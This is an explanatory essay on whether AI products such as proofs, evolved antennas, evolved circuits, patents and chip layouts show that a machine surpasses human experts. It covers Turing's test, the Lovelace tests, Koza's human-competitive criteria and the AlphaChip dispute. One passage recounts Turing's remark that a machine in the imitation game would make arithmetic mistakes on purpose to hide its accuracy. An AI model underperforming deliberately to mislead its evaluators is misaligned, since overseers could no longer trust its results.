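# Can an AI's achievements show that it surpasses human intelligence? Science, code, devices and prizes as tests

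## Judging a machine by what it produces

One way to assess whether a machine is more intelligent than people is to look at what it produces, such as a proof, a scientific paper, a program, a working device or a prize-winning result. An achievement criterion is a test under which a machine counts as intelligent because of its products, regardless of how it works internally. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued over such tests since 1950, when these products were still hypothetical. Machines now produce them, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) cite them as signs that their systems have overtaken human experts.

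Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told the Adipec energy conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 that AI had been "mostly not as smart as our smartest scientists" and was now "mostly smarter than them", according to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists* gives a slightly longer version of the quotation, in which the first comparison describes AI at the beginning of the year.

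"Mostly" could mean smarter on most of the tasks that scientists do, or smarter than most of the best scientists, and Altman does not name a measure of "smarter" in either report. He said in the same conversation that OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, though The National could not immediately verify this. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, in *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* ("Sam Altman claims that artificial intelligence is already smarter than the best scientists"), objected that he had offered no concrete evidence for the comparison. Even if a proof were verified, someone would still have to explain why it is evidence of how AI compares with scientists in general, and how strong that evidence is.

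### Turing's substitute for a definition

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss. Settling it by the ordinary use of the words would mean taking an opinion poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing forecast that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes.

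Gonçalves points out in *Can machines think?* that Turing used chess as his test of machine intelligence for several years before replacing it with question and answer. Questions are attractive because they let the interrogator ask for a poem, a sum or a chess move in the same sitting.

One of Turing's sample questions is the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer comes after about half a minute and is 105,621, which is a hundred too low. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would give it away. So the game rewards a machine for hiding whatever it does better than a person. A win could show that a machine matches people in conversation, but no result could show that it has surpassed them, which is what Altman claims.

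Turing also saw that a machine might lose the imitation game because it thinks in a way very unlike a person's. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that nobody need worry about it if some machine did win. On his account, winning is good evidence that a machine thinks, but losing doesn't show whether it does.

Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, demanded that a machine show more than performance. The introduction to *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a discussion in which he and Turing both took part, traces this demand to his lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949. Jefferson would not grant that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto out of thoughts and emotions that it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks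 is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, he said, people rely on the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

His other reply is more useful for judging achievements. Turing imagined giving the sonnet-writer an oral exam, like those universities use to find out whether students have understood something or learnt it by rote. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the poem's comparison. The candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate replies that the phrase means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up an "easy contrivance", a phrase he took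 to cover tricks such as playing back a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

Turing concedes something to Jefferson here. A sonnet on its own could be a recording, so Turing gives the machine credit for how it answers questions about the sonnet that nobody prepared for. He did not claim to explain consciousness, only that the test could go ahead without an explanation. Philosophers have since doubted that even perfect answers would be enough, most famously John Searle with his Chinese room and Ned Block with his lookup table.

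An older objection is that machines cannot be original. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and does only what people know how to order it to do. Turing answered that the evidence she had gave her no reason to believe a machine could originate anything, but did not show that no machine could. In response to the stronger claim that a machine can never do anything really new, he asked who could be certain that their own original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He also disputed the claim that machines never surprise anyone, saying that they often surprised him because people do not see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it.

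The remark about teaching is the better of these replies because it applies the same standard of originality to people and machines, and by that standard nobody starts from nothing. Surprise is a poor measure of novelty. Turing admitted that he was often surprised because he had done his own calculations in a hurry, and a result that surprises one reader may have been known to a specialist for years.

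Two later tests were named after Lovelace. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed the first in 2001. According to *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), a machine passes that test if it produces something by a process it could repeat and its designer cannot explain how it did so. Whether the designer can explain it depends at least as much on the designer's knowledge as on the machine's ability. Turing had wanted his game to admit machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, but he did not count the builders' ignorance in the machine's favour.

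Mark Riedl dropped the condition in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014). In his version, a human judge picks a type of work, such as a story, and sets constraints on it in ordinary language. The machine passes if the judge accepts the result, provided an average person could reasonably meet the demand. The judge can then set something harder. As *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) explains, a machine's score is the number of challenges it passes before it fails, averaged over the judges. Riedl's test can rank machines, but it demands no more than an average person can do, so, like Turing's game, it can't show that a machine surpasses the best scientists.

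### Definitions that require surpassing people

The statistician I. J. Good set a much higher standard. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). He started from the claim that human survival depends on building one early, and argued that it would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing better machines. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

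The usual word today is superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used it for an intellect that far outdoes even the ablest people "in practically every field", among which he counted social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. He left open whether such an intellect would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which do things that no individual can, arguing that they are not intellects and are worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a conversation. Altman told his audience in Abu Dhabi that the mathematical result had come from 10,000 agents, AI models that take many steps on their own with the help of tools, working together without a hierarchy. It is unclear under Bostrom's definition whether 10,000 cooperating copies of a model are one intellect or something more like a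 research institute, which he would exclude.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test", whose results are easier to count. The test, quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, requires AI programs to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform, and measures progress by the share of those jobs they can do. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the research institute MIRI, treats the test as a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MIRI uses to mean human-level AI. MIRI rates the test as more demanding than asking a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree. Altman's remarks also included the claim that AI could now do "a lot of parts" of many white-collar jobs. That falls short of Nilsson's test, because an employer may still need a person for the remaining parts.

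### Definition, sign and condition

People use achievements in three ways in these arguments, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Achievement can be part of the definition of intelligence. Good and Bostrom define their terms by what a machine can do better than people, so a machine's inner life doesn't affect whether it meets their definitions. But Good's definition covers every intellectual activity. A machine falls short of it if any person is still better in even one field, so no single success can show that a machine meets it.

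An achievement can be a *sufficient sign* of intelligence, meaning that a machine could not have managed it without being intelligent. Turing treated success in his imitation game as such a sign. Success at too narrow a task is not enough. A pocket calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers faster than any mathematician, but this doesn't show that it is more intelligent.

An achievement can also be treated as a *necessary condition*, as when a sceptic says that no machine is intelligent until it has done work worthy of a Nobel Prize. Nearly everyone who has ever lived fails that condition, yet nobody concludes that they lack intelligence. The condition is much more reasonable for the claim that a machine has surpassed the best scientists, because some of them do meet it. How strict a condition should be depends on the comparison class, the group of humans with whom the machine is compared.

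An exam that works well on people can also mislead about machines. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, explains that designers of human tests assume that every test taker has the basic features of human intelligence. A person who passes a bar exam can almost certainly also follow a conversation with a client and notice when a document is missing. The examiners don't check for these abilities, so a machine may pass without having them.

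### How much one achievement should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the problem more exact. In terms of odds it is:

odds after the achievement = odds before × (probability of the achievement if the claim is true ÷ probability of the achievement if it is false)

Suppose a system is either broadly superior to the best scientists or superior only where answers can be checked, as in mathematics or programming, where it can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. To use invented numbers, an observer who has seen no results gives odds of 1 to 9 that the system is broadly superior, which is a probability of 10%. The system then proves a hard theorem. A broadly superior system would do this with probability 0.9, and one that is superior only where answers can be checked would do it with probability 0.3. The proof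 is three times as likely if the system is broadly superior, so the odds become 3 to 9. The probability of broad superiority therefore rises to 25%, which means the claim is still probably false.

Most of the disagreement about AI achievements is about the 0.3, the probability that a narrower system would produce the same result. How impressive a result is matters less than how hard it would be to get without the broad ability. If a narrower system had only a 0.03 probability of producing the result, the same observer would end up 77% confident that the AI has the broad ability.

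The calculation also shows why several similar results are weaker evidence than they seem. The odds can be multiplied by 3 for each further theorem only if each is independent evidence. In that case, a second theorem would take the observer to even odds and a third to 75%. But once a system has proved one hard theorem, it is likely to prove a second whether or not it is broadly superior. The chance might be 0.98 if it is and 0.95 if it is not, and the second theorem would then raise the observer's probability of superiority from 25% to just under 26%. A success at a different kind of work would raise it much more.

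### The standard that moves

People who think the sceptics unfair have long complained of the "AI effect", the tendency to decide, whenever a machine meets a standard for intelligence, that the standard was never about intelligence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* credits the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter with a version in which people dismiss each skill as mechanical to keep humanity distinct. Chess was seen as a sign of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it mattered less. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 with little news coverage.

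Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* also argues that people a hundred years ago would have counted fast calculation and a large memory as intelligence, and that they stopped once computers had both. It argues that AI now combines those abilities with a roughly human command of language, so it can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, which no person can do. The post concludes that AI is already superintelligent, while granting that people remain better at some things. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in practically every field, so a system that is superhuman at some tasks but poor at others that people find easy would not meet it. This part of the disagreement is about what "superintelligent" means.

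A more respectable reason for lowering the value of a test after a machine passes it is that the result can show the test was weaker evidence of intelligence than people thought. The blogger amistrongeryet observes in *Beyond the Turing Test* that work on machine intelligence teaches people as much about the question as about the answer. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to guess that only a generally intelligent machine could beat a world chess champion. Deep Blue could do little else, so a win without general intelligence had been much more likely than people supposed. Changing one's mind about that is ordinary learning. The complaint does have force against someone who never says what result would count, or who discounts an achievement without showing that a narrower system could have produced it.

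### Five questions to put to an achievement

Both halves of that ratio depend on details that a headline leaves out. Five questions bring out most of them.

1. *Who did the work?* Lovelace's objection survives here as a practical matter of attribution, of deciding how much of a result is due to the machine and how much to the people and earlier work around it. People choose the problem, and they build the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and repeated attempts. If they also supplied the main idea, the result says little about the machine.

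2. *Was it new?* Turing was right that human originality also grows from teaching, so a result does not have to come from nowhere. But finding an answer in an old paper takes a different ability from working it out, and a reader who does not know the old paper cannot tell which has happened.

3. *Who judged it?* A computer can check some proofs line by line. A story needs human judges, as in Riedl's test, and their taste comes into the verdict. The company that built the system has an interest in the answer.

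4. *Which humans is the comparison with, and at what cost?* Riedl compared machines with an average person, Good with anyone however clever, and Altman with "our smartest scientists". Time and money matter as well. Altman's 10,000 agents worked for about four days, which comes to roughly 110 years of work for a single agent, and it is not obvious whether the fair human counterpart is one mathematician over a weekend or a large department over a year.

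5. *Does the ability carry over to other work?* Descartes thought that this was where machines would always fail. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes, he called reason a "universal instrument" that serves in all kinds of situations, whereas a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each action. Programmable computers have removed his mechanical reason for thinking so. The question itself is still open for any particular system, and the way to find out is to give the system that proved the theorem some quite different work, such as designing an experiment, and see how it does.

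## Evolved antennas and circuits, and Koza's list of human-competitive results

Engineers were using computers to invent circuits and antennas by imitating natural selection long before anyone compared language models with scientists. Turing had suggested the idea in 1948, when he named a "genetical or evolutionary search" as one of three routes to an intelligent program, according to *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010). John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, did much to develop genetic programming, a version in which a computer breeds programs.

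A run begins with a population of programs that the computer generates at random. In circuit design, each program is a set of building instructions that starts from something very simple, often a single wire, and adds components and connections. The computer follows the instructions, simulates the resulting circuit and gives the program a score, called its fitness, for how close the circuit comes to what the engineer asked for. It then picks parents for the next generation, and programs with higher scores are more likely to be picked. It copies some programs unchanged, makes small random changes to others (mutation), and swaps parts between pairs of parents (recombination, or crossover). The new population replaces the old one and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of generations.

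One of Koza's targets was a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The best circuit in the first, random population had a single working part, a capacitor that diverted some of the signal to ground. It filtered the signal slightly, which gave selection a starting point. The best circuit at the end of the run was a seven-rung ladder, with a capacitor and an inductor in each rung, and it infringed a patent George Campbell obtained in 1917.

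### The eight conditions

Koza calls a machine-made result *human-competitive* if it meets at least one of eight conditions:

- (A) Someone patented the same invention in the past, or the result improves on a patented invention or would qualify for a patent today.
- (B) It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal once published as new science.
- (C) It equals or beats a result in an archive kept by an internationally recognised panel of experts.
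- (D) It is publishable as a new scientific result in its own right, regardless of its mechanical origin.
- (E) It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made a series of improvements.
- (F) It equals or beats a result that counted as an achievement in its field when someone first discovered it.
- (G) It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
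- (H) It wins or holds its own in a regulated contest against people or programs written by people.

*Definition of “Human-Competitive”* requires a result to qualify for the label regardless of whether a machine produced it. It is not enough for researchers in machine intelligence to find the result interesting.

By 2010 Koza had counted at least 76 results from genetic programming that met the standard, in fields from quantum computing to software repair. Thirty-one involved patents, and in 29 of those the program had matched or infringed something people had already patented. The other two were patentable new inventions involving controllers, the devices that keep a machine or process at a chosen setting. Arriving at Campbell's filter in 1996 demonstrated the method well, but it only matched what an engineer had done by 1917.

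Those numbers understate how original the designs were. Koza examined six patented electrical circuits and six patented lens systems. In each group, only one evolved design infringed the patent, and the other five did the same job in a different way. He explains that a specification usually has many solutions, and that the program is not particularly biased toward the one a human inventor happened to find.

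The Humies, an annual competition, has awarded prizes since 2004 for human-competitive results from genetic programming and related methods. Entrants submit a published paper and state which conditions it meets, and a committee of researchers picks the winners, who share $10,000. In 2025 there were 15 entries and eight finalists, according to SIGEVO, the professional group for the field.

The judges have sometimes been stricter than Koza. The 2004 Humies record marks Brian Lam's work on image textures and Lukas Sekanina's image filters as "Not Human-Competitive", but both are among Koza's 76. The organisers have since tightened the rules. From 2026, the Humies' *Call For Entries* requires a result to be patentable as new today, appear in a peer-reviewed journal as new science, beat the latest human solution to a hard problem, or win a regulated contest. Matching an old patent or finishing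 mid-table in a contest no longer counts. The organisers also ask for an "arms length" standard, so the opinion of the author, or of the author's employer or close associates, cannot establish that a result is competitive. That is a better safeguard than most company announcements about AI offer, although the judges come from the field whose successes they reward.

### An antenna for three small satellites

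Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden won one of the 2004 gold awards for an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, which was to send up three satellites, each about half a metre across, to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings. According to Linden, Hornby and colleagues, the antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and 15 cm wide. At angles between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical, all the way round, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in every direction. It also had to reflect very little power back at two frequencies, one for sending and one for receiving. The difficulty was covering such wide angles and both frequencies with one small antenna.

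The team settled on a wire antenna with four identical arms, so the computer had to design only one arm and copy it. In one of the two versions of the search, each candidate was a small program whose instructions either added a straight piece of wire or turned the direction of building by some angle. A simulator calculated how the finished antenna would perform, and the computer combined three penalties into a score, where lower was better:

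score = penalty for reflected power × error in signal strength × penalty for directions below the minimum

While the first evolved antenna was in flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, so the antenna also needed some signal near the vertical. The first design's four symmetrical arms gave no signal straight up. The team switched to a single arm and ruled out branches, which had been hard to build accurately. Because the satellites would spin, it also changed the score to reward a signal that was even all the way round. The team had a new prototype within a month.

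A contractor had already designed an antenna for the ST5 mission by conventional methods. Each satellite carried two antennas. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, a pair of the contractor's antennas reached 38% efficiency, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93%, and one of each reached 80%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, and the contractor's took about five. ST5 launched on 22 March 2006 with the evolved design as one of its antennas. Linden and colleagues call the evolved antenna the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

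Tests at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that the antenna met the requirements. How it compares with human work is less certain. In their entry for the Humies, Lohn, Hornby and Linden call their first evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the contractor's, but also say that the contractor's antenna did not meet the mission's requirements. Both could be true if it fell short on only some of them. The contractor had won the job against several competitors, so its antenna was a professional standard, but one firm's design does not show the best that people could do. The dispute over AlphaChip, Google's system for laying out computer chips, also concerns the strength of the human baseline.

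Much of the credit belongs to the engineers. They chose the type of antenna, wrote the formula for scoring designs and worked out why the symmetrical design would fail in the new orbit. The same laboratory later evolved an antenna for a NASA communications satellite, but its engineers first had to adapt the method by choosing a different basic shape and a new way of describing it to the computer.

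### A circuit that its maker could not explain

A simulator contains only the physics that its programmers put in. In a 1996 experiment, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex instead tested every candidate circuit on a real chip, which could be rewired by loading new settings into its memory. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's cells to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit was meant to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

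This is easy with a clock to time the signal, but Thompson provided none. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, and the tones were about 100,000 times slower. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the functions and connections of the 100 cells. Thompson began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit on the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 strings in that generation came from parents chosen by rank, with recombination 70% of the time and an average of 2.7 mutations per string.

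The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220 the best one was mostly copying its input to its output, and by generation 650 it had begun to respond differently to the tones. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

Thompson switched off cells one at a time and found that the final circuit needed only 32 of the 100. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but could not say which. He and a colleague later simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version worked. They also found that the circuit seemed completely inactive while a pulse was coming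 in, yet responded correctly to the pulse's length within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended.

The circuit worked perfectly only within the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved. When Thompson loaded the same settings into another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%, but another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance there.

Thompson's puzzlement isn't enough for the circuit to pass the Lovelace Test, which requires that the designer be unable to explain how the product was made. He could explain every step by which the computer had arrived at the circuit, though not how its electronics worked. Similarly, a plant breeder may be unable to explain the biochemistry of a new rose, but nobody concludes from this that the breeding was intelligent.

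### Invention by blind search

In such a search, the computer makes changes blindly, without estimating whether they will help, and selection keeps the ones that do. Natural selection produced wings and eyes in the same way, with no understanding of flight or optics. If a process like this can invent an antenna, then inventing one is not enough to show general intelligence. Linden and colleagues contrast their automated search through millions of designs with "intelligent search by engineers" through far fewer. As with Deep Blue's win at chess, their success makes the next machine-made invention weaker evidence of broader intelligence.

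Blind search is still very different from guessing. Thompson's run made roughly 250,000 trials among 2<sup>1800</sup> possible settings, a number with 542 digits, so picking strings at random would have been hopeless. His search succeeded because the score rewarded tiny improvements. Earlier experiments, in which the score registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. Thompson himself found the score that worked, which was part of solving the problem.

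Koza's conditions can be defended well against the objection because they are tests of results, not minds. A filter that does the same job as a patented one is just as useful whatever produced it. This defence supports the label "human-competitive", but not the stronger claim that the machine is as intelligent as the people it competes with, because a test of results alone can't distinguish understanding from a long search.

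Koza seems to want something closer to the stronger claim. He presents his results as progress in machine intelligence, and quotes the AI pioneer Arthur Samuel, who said the aim was behaviour "which if done by humans, would be assumed to involve the use of intelligence". People assume that a human antenna designer used intelligence because no human can test millions of designs. A computer can, so the same assumption doesn't apply to a computer that produces a good antenna.

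The range of fields is better evidence, and Koza points out that his programs needed little specialist knowledge to cover it. To evolve lenses, his group used only the standard format for describing a lens system. But the simulator that scored the lenses had the laws of optics built in, and a person had to define success for each problem. Each run also started from a random population, so earlier work on filters didn't help the search for lenses. More computing power did help, as the first machine Koza's group used produced no human-competitive results and one 13,900 times as fast produced 12.

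The objection is weaker when the changes are not blind. Universiteit Leiden's *Award for a method that can create even better algorithms* (2025) reports that Niki van Stein's team won one of the 2025 Humies for a method that creates and refines algorithms. In this method, called LLaMEA, a large language model writes and revises the candidates, drawing on a great deal of human-written code. Its changes can be educated guesses, but its reliance on human code makes it harder to separate the machine's contribution from the programmers'.

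### The patent office as judge

Koza's first condition relies on patent examiners, who have no stake in whether machines are intelligent. They ask whether an invention is new, and whether it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. A person of ordinary skill is a much lower standard of comparison than Altman's "smartest scientists". Under US patent law, how an invention was made also does not count against it, so someone can patent an invention they came upon by accident.

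A patent application must name an inventor, however. From 2018 Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, filed applications in several countries for a flashing emergency light and a food container with a fractal surface. He named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor of both and said it had devised them on its own. The US patent office refused the applications. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal, because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, and in December of that year the UK Supreme Court ruled that an inventor must be human under British law too. South Africa had granted Thaler a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether an invention is new.

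The American and British judges were interpreting statutes and did not decide that DABUS was incapable of inventing. The UK court assumed that Thaler's account of the machine was correct, and left open whether the law should protect inventions that machines make by themselves.

In February 2024, the US patent office issued guidance on inventions made with the help of AI. It required a person to have contributed significantly to each claimed invention, based on the test that courts use for joint human inventors. In November 2025, the office replaced that guidance with a simpler rule. It now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or software, and asks whether a person conceived the invention, meaning they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in their own mind.

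That question is awkward for an evolved design, because nobody may have had the design in mind until the computer produced it. Koza credits genetic programming with creating the two new controller inventions, but the 2005 US patent that covers them names Martin Keane, Matthew Streeter and Koza himself as the inventors. Other applicants have good reason to name people too, since an application that names only a machine will fail. A patent is therefore reasonable evidence that a machine-made device was new, but it doesn't reliably show how much of the work the machine did.

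## Chip design by machine and the dispute over AlphaChip

NASA's evolved antenna did better than one contractor's design, which left open how well the best engineers could have done. Chip designers have argued over a similar question since 2021, when Google researchers announced that a machine could lay out parts of a computer chip at least as well as human experts, in hours instead of months. Google uses the system, now called AlphaChip, for its own chips. Its critics say that human experts and a search method from the 1980s both produce better layouts.

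### What placement involves

Designers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a unit for arithmetic. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memories, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. Placement means choosing a position for each of them. Engineers judge the result by several measures, and improving one often worsens another:

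- Wire length is the total length of the connections.
- Timing is whether signals arrive before the chip's clock needs them. Engineers look at how late the latest signal is, and at the total for all the late ones.
- Congestion is how badly the wires compete for space in crowded regions.
- Power and area are the electricity the circuit uses and the room it takes up.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained a neural network to place macros by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The network places one macro at a time, largest first, on a grid that averages 30 rows and 30 columns. After the last macro, a simpler program positions clusters of standard cells by treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together. Only then does the network get its reward:

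reward = −wire length − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

Density is how tightly the parts are packed. All three terms are quick estimates. For example, the estimated wire length for a group of connected parts is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle enclosing them. The reward leaves out timing and power because commercial software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate a layout properly, and the network needs tens of thousands of examples. The researchers relied on shorter wires to improve both timing and power.

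The team first trained the network for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips on which the company runs AI. They then ran it for up to six hours on each of five blocks not used in training. They compared its layouts with the one that Google's engineers had produced for the previous TPU over several months. In *Nature*, the team claimed that the network produced layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones on all key metrics in under six hours.

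The comparison was closer than that claim suggests. Both sets of layouts met the timing and congestion requirements. In the machine's layouts, the latest signal was less late on all five blocks, and power use and wire length were lower on three. But total lateness was worse on three blocks, and horizontal congestion was worse on four. On one block, the machine's layout used 12% less power but had about 70% more total lateness.

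### The dispute

The first challenge came from inside Google, where a second team claimed in a 2022 paper that simulated annealing beat the new method. Annealing starts with a complete layout and repeatedly moves or swaps parts at random. It keeps changes that improve the score, and sometimes accepts one that lowers it so that the search doesn't get stuck. Google declined to publish the paper after a committee found that the paper's experiments did not support its conclusions.

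Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), a group at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), then tested Google's public code on openly available chip designs and found that annealing and human experts did better. A peer-reviewed journal accepted a much expanded version of the paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, combined the two studies into a general critique in *The False Dawn* (2023). He argued that Google's method performed worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software. In September 2023, *Nature* warned readers that the performance claims in Google's paper "have been called into question" and began an investigation. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the researchers. Google released a pre-trained version of the network at the same time,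 and Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* described the layouts as "superhuman".

The two sides disagree about what the addendum settled. Markov (2024) argues in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that the addendum answered none of the major concerns and added only one more secret block. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) responded to his article with *That Chip Has Sailed*, which quotes a *Nature* editor as saying that "there is little that actually needs correcting".

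Hardly anyone in this dispute is neutral. Cheng and Kahng helped to write RePlAce, a placement program that the *Nature* paper claimed to beat. Goldie and colleagues, who were defending their own work, say that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and did not disclose that he co-wrote one of the two studies he was reviewing. Markov also reports fraud allegations from a former Google employee's lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny them and cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that the former employee had said he had no evidence for his suspicion.

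### What the retests settled

Everyone agrees that UCSD's 2023 test left out pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compare this to judging a version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that had never seen a game. On Ariane, a public processor design, their network needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the result it reached in six hours with it. They also object that UCSD used 26 processes to collect training experience instead of 512, stopped training too early, and tested on older technologies, with 45- and 12-nanometre features, when Google's blocks were below 7 nanometres.

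Cheng and colleagues addressed most of this in their expanded study. They started from Google's own pre-trained network, used 256 processes to collect training data, doubled the training steps and added 7-nanometre designs. Citing a Google paper, they argue that using fewer than 512 processes slows training but doesn't worsen the results. They tested three processor designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. Annealing needed less wire than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases and scored better on AlphaChip's own objective in six, but AlphaChip had less total signal lateness in more than half. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases. A commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wiring in eight of the nine cases.

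The difference in computing time was even larger. For one four-core processor, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, while annealing used about 900 and the Cadence program used fewer than three.

Some of the retest's results also went against the critics. Markov had stressed that Google's method used starting positions from commercial software, which the *Nature* paper did not disclose. These positions had improved some results by 7–10% in the first UCSD study, but with the newer code, Cheng and colleagues found that removing them made little difference. They also found that pre-training can be essential. On a design with 532 macros, the network failed to learn from scratch but succeeded when it started from Google's pre-trained version, although annealing still found a better layout in about a twentieth of the time.

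UCSD's most damaging finding is that AlphaChip's reward is a weak guide to the quality of the finished chip. Across 30 good layouts of one design, the rank correlation between the reward and the final wire length was 0.40, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship. For the timing of the latest signal, it was 0.05. A network can therefore get very good at its training task without making a faster chip. Goldie and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this criticism by saying that weak correlations are normal in machine learning. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) favours learning the reward from layouts by human experts, which casts doubt on the claim that the machine has already overtaken them.

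Neither side disputes that AlphaChip's layouts went into real chips. Goldie and colleagues count 10, 15 and 25 of them in three successive TPU generations. Markov suggests that Google may have used an inferior in-house method on blocks where it did little harm. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a multi-billion-dollar project, and say it took them a long time to win the TPU engineers' trust.

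Their best evidence is a blind study from May 2020. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by the human experts and then two commercial programs. It beat one of the programs 13 to 4 and the other 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Software licences forbid publishing such comparisons in detail.

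This is hard to reconcile with UCSD's results, but both could be right. AlphaChip may work well on Google's blocks, which Markov thinks are less tightly packed than most commercial designs, and badly on other designs. UCSD also left out a newer version that places standard cells with a better program, because it wanted to test the 2021 claims. Google has not released its blocks, so nobody outside the company can check how well AlphaChip works on them. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction of the *Nature* results.

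### Which humans, with what tools

Whether a machine is "better than human" depends on which humans it is compared with and how long they worked. The *Nature* paper does not say how experienced Google's engineers were or how many hours they worked on each block. The "months" it reports may include waiting for software or for other teams to change the circuit. The experts in the UCSD study, who came from IBM, ETH Zurich and UCSD itself, needed less than 12 hours per design. They worked on different circuits, so this doesn't prove that Google's engineers were slow, but it shows that a human layout doesn't have to take months.

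In comparing a machine's layout with a human's, the tools used matter as much as the time allowed. No engineer places millions of cells by hand, so a "human" layout is the joint work of a person and a program. If a commercial program makes a better layout in twenty minutes, as Cadence's did for the four-core processor, beating engineers who didn't use it is a weak result. And if only one company can run a comparison, everyone else has to take its word for the result. Koza's conditions for human-competitive results include success in a regulated contest, and chip placement has had public contests for years. The *Nature* paper did not use those contests' test circuits, though a later paper by the same team used one set.

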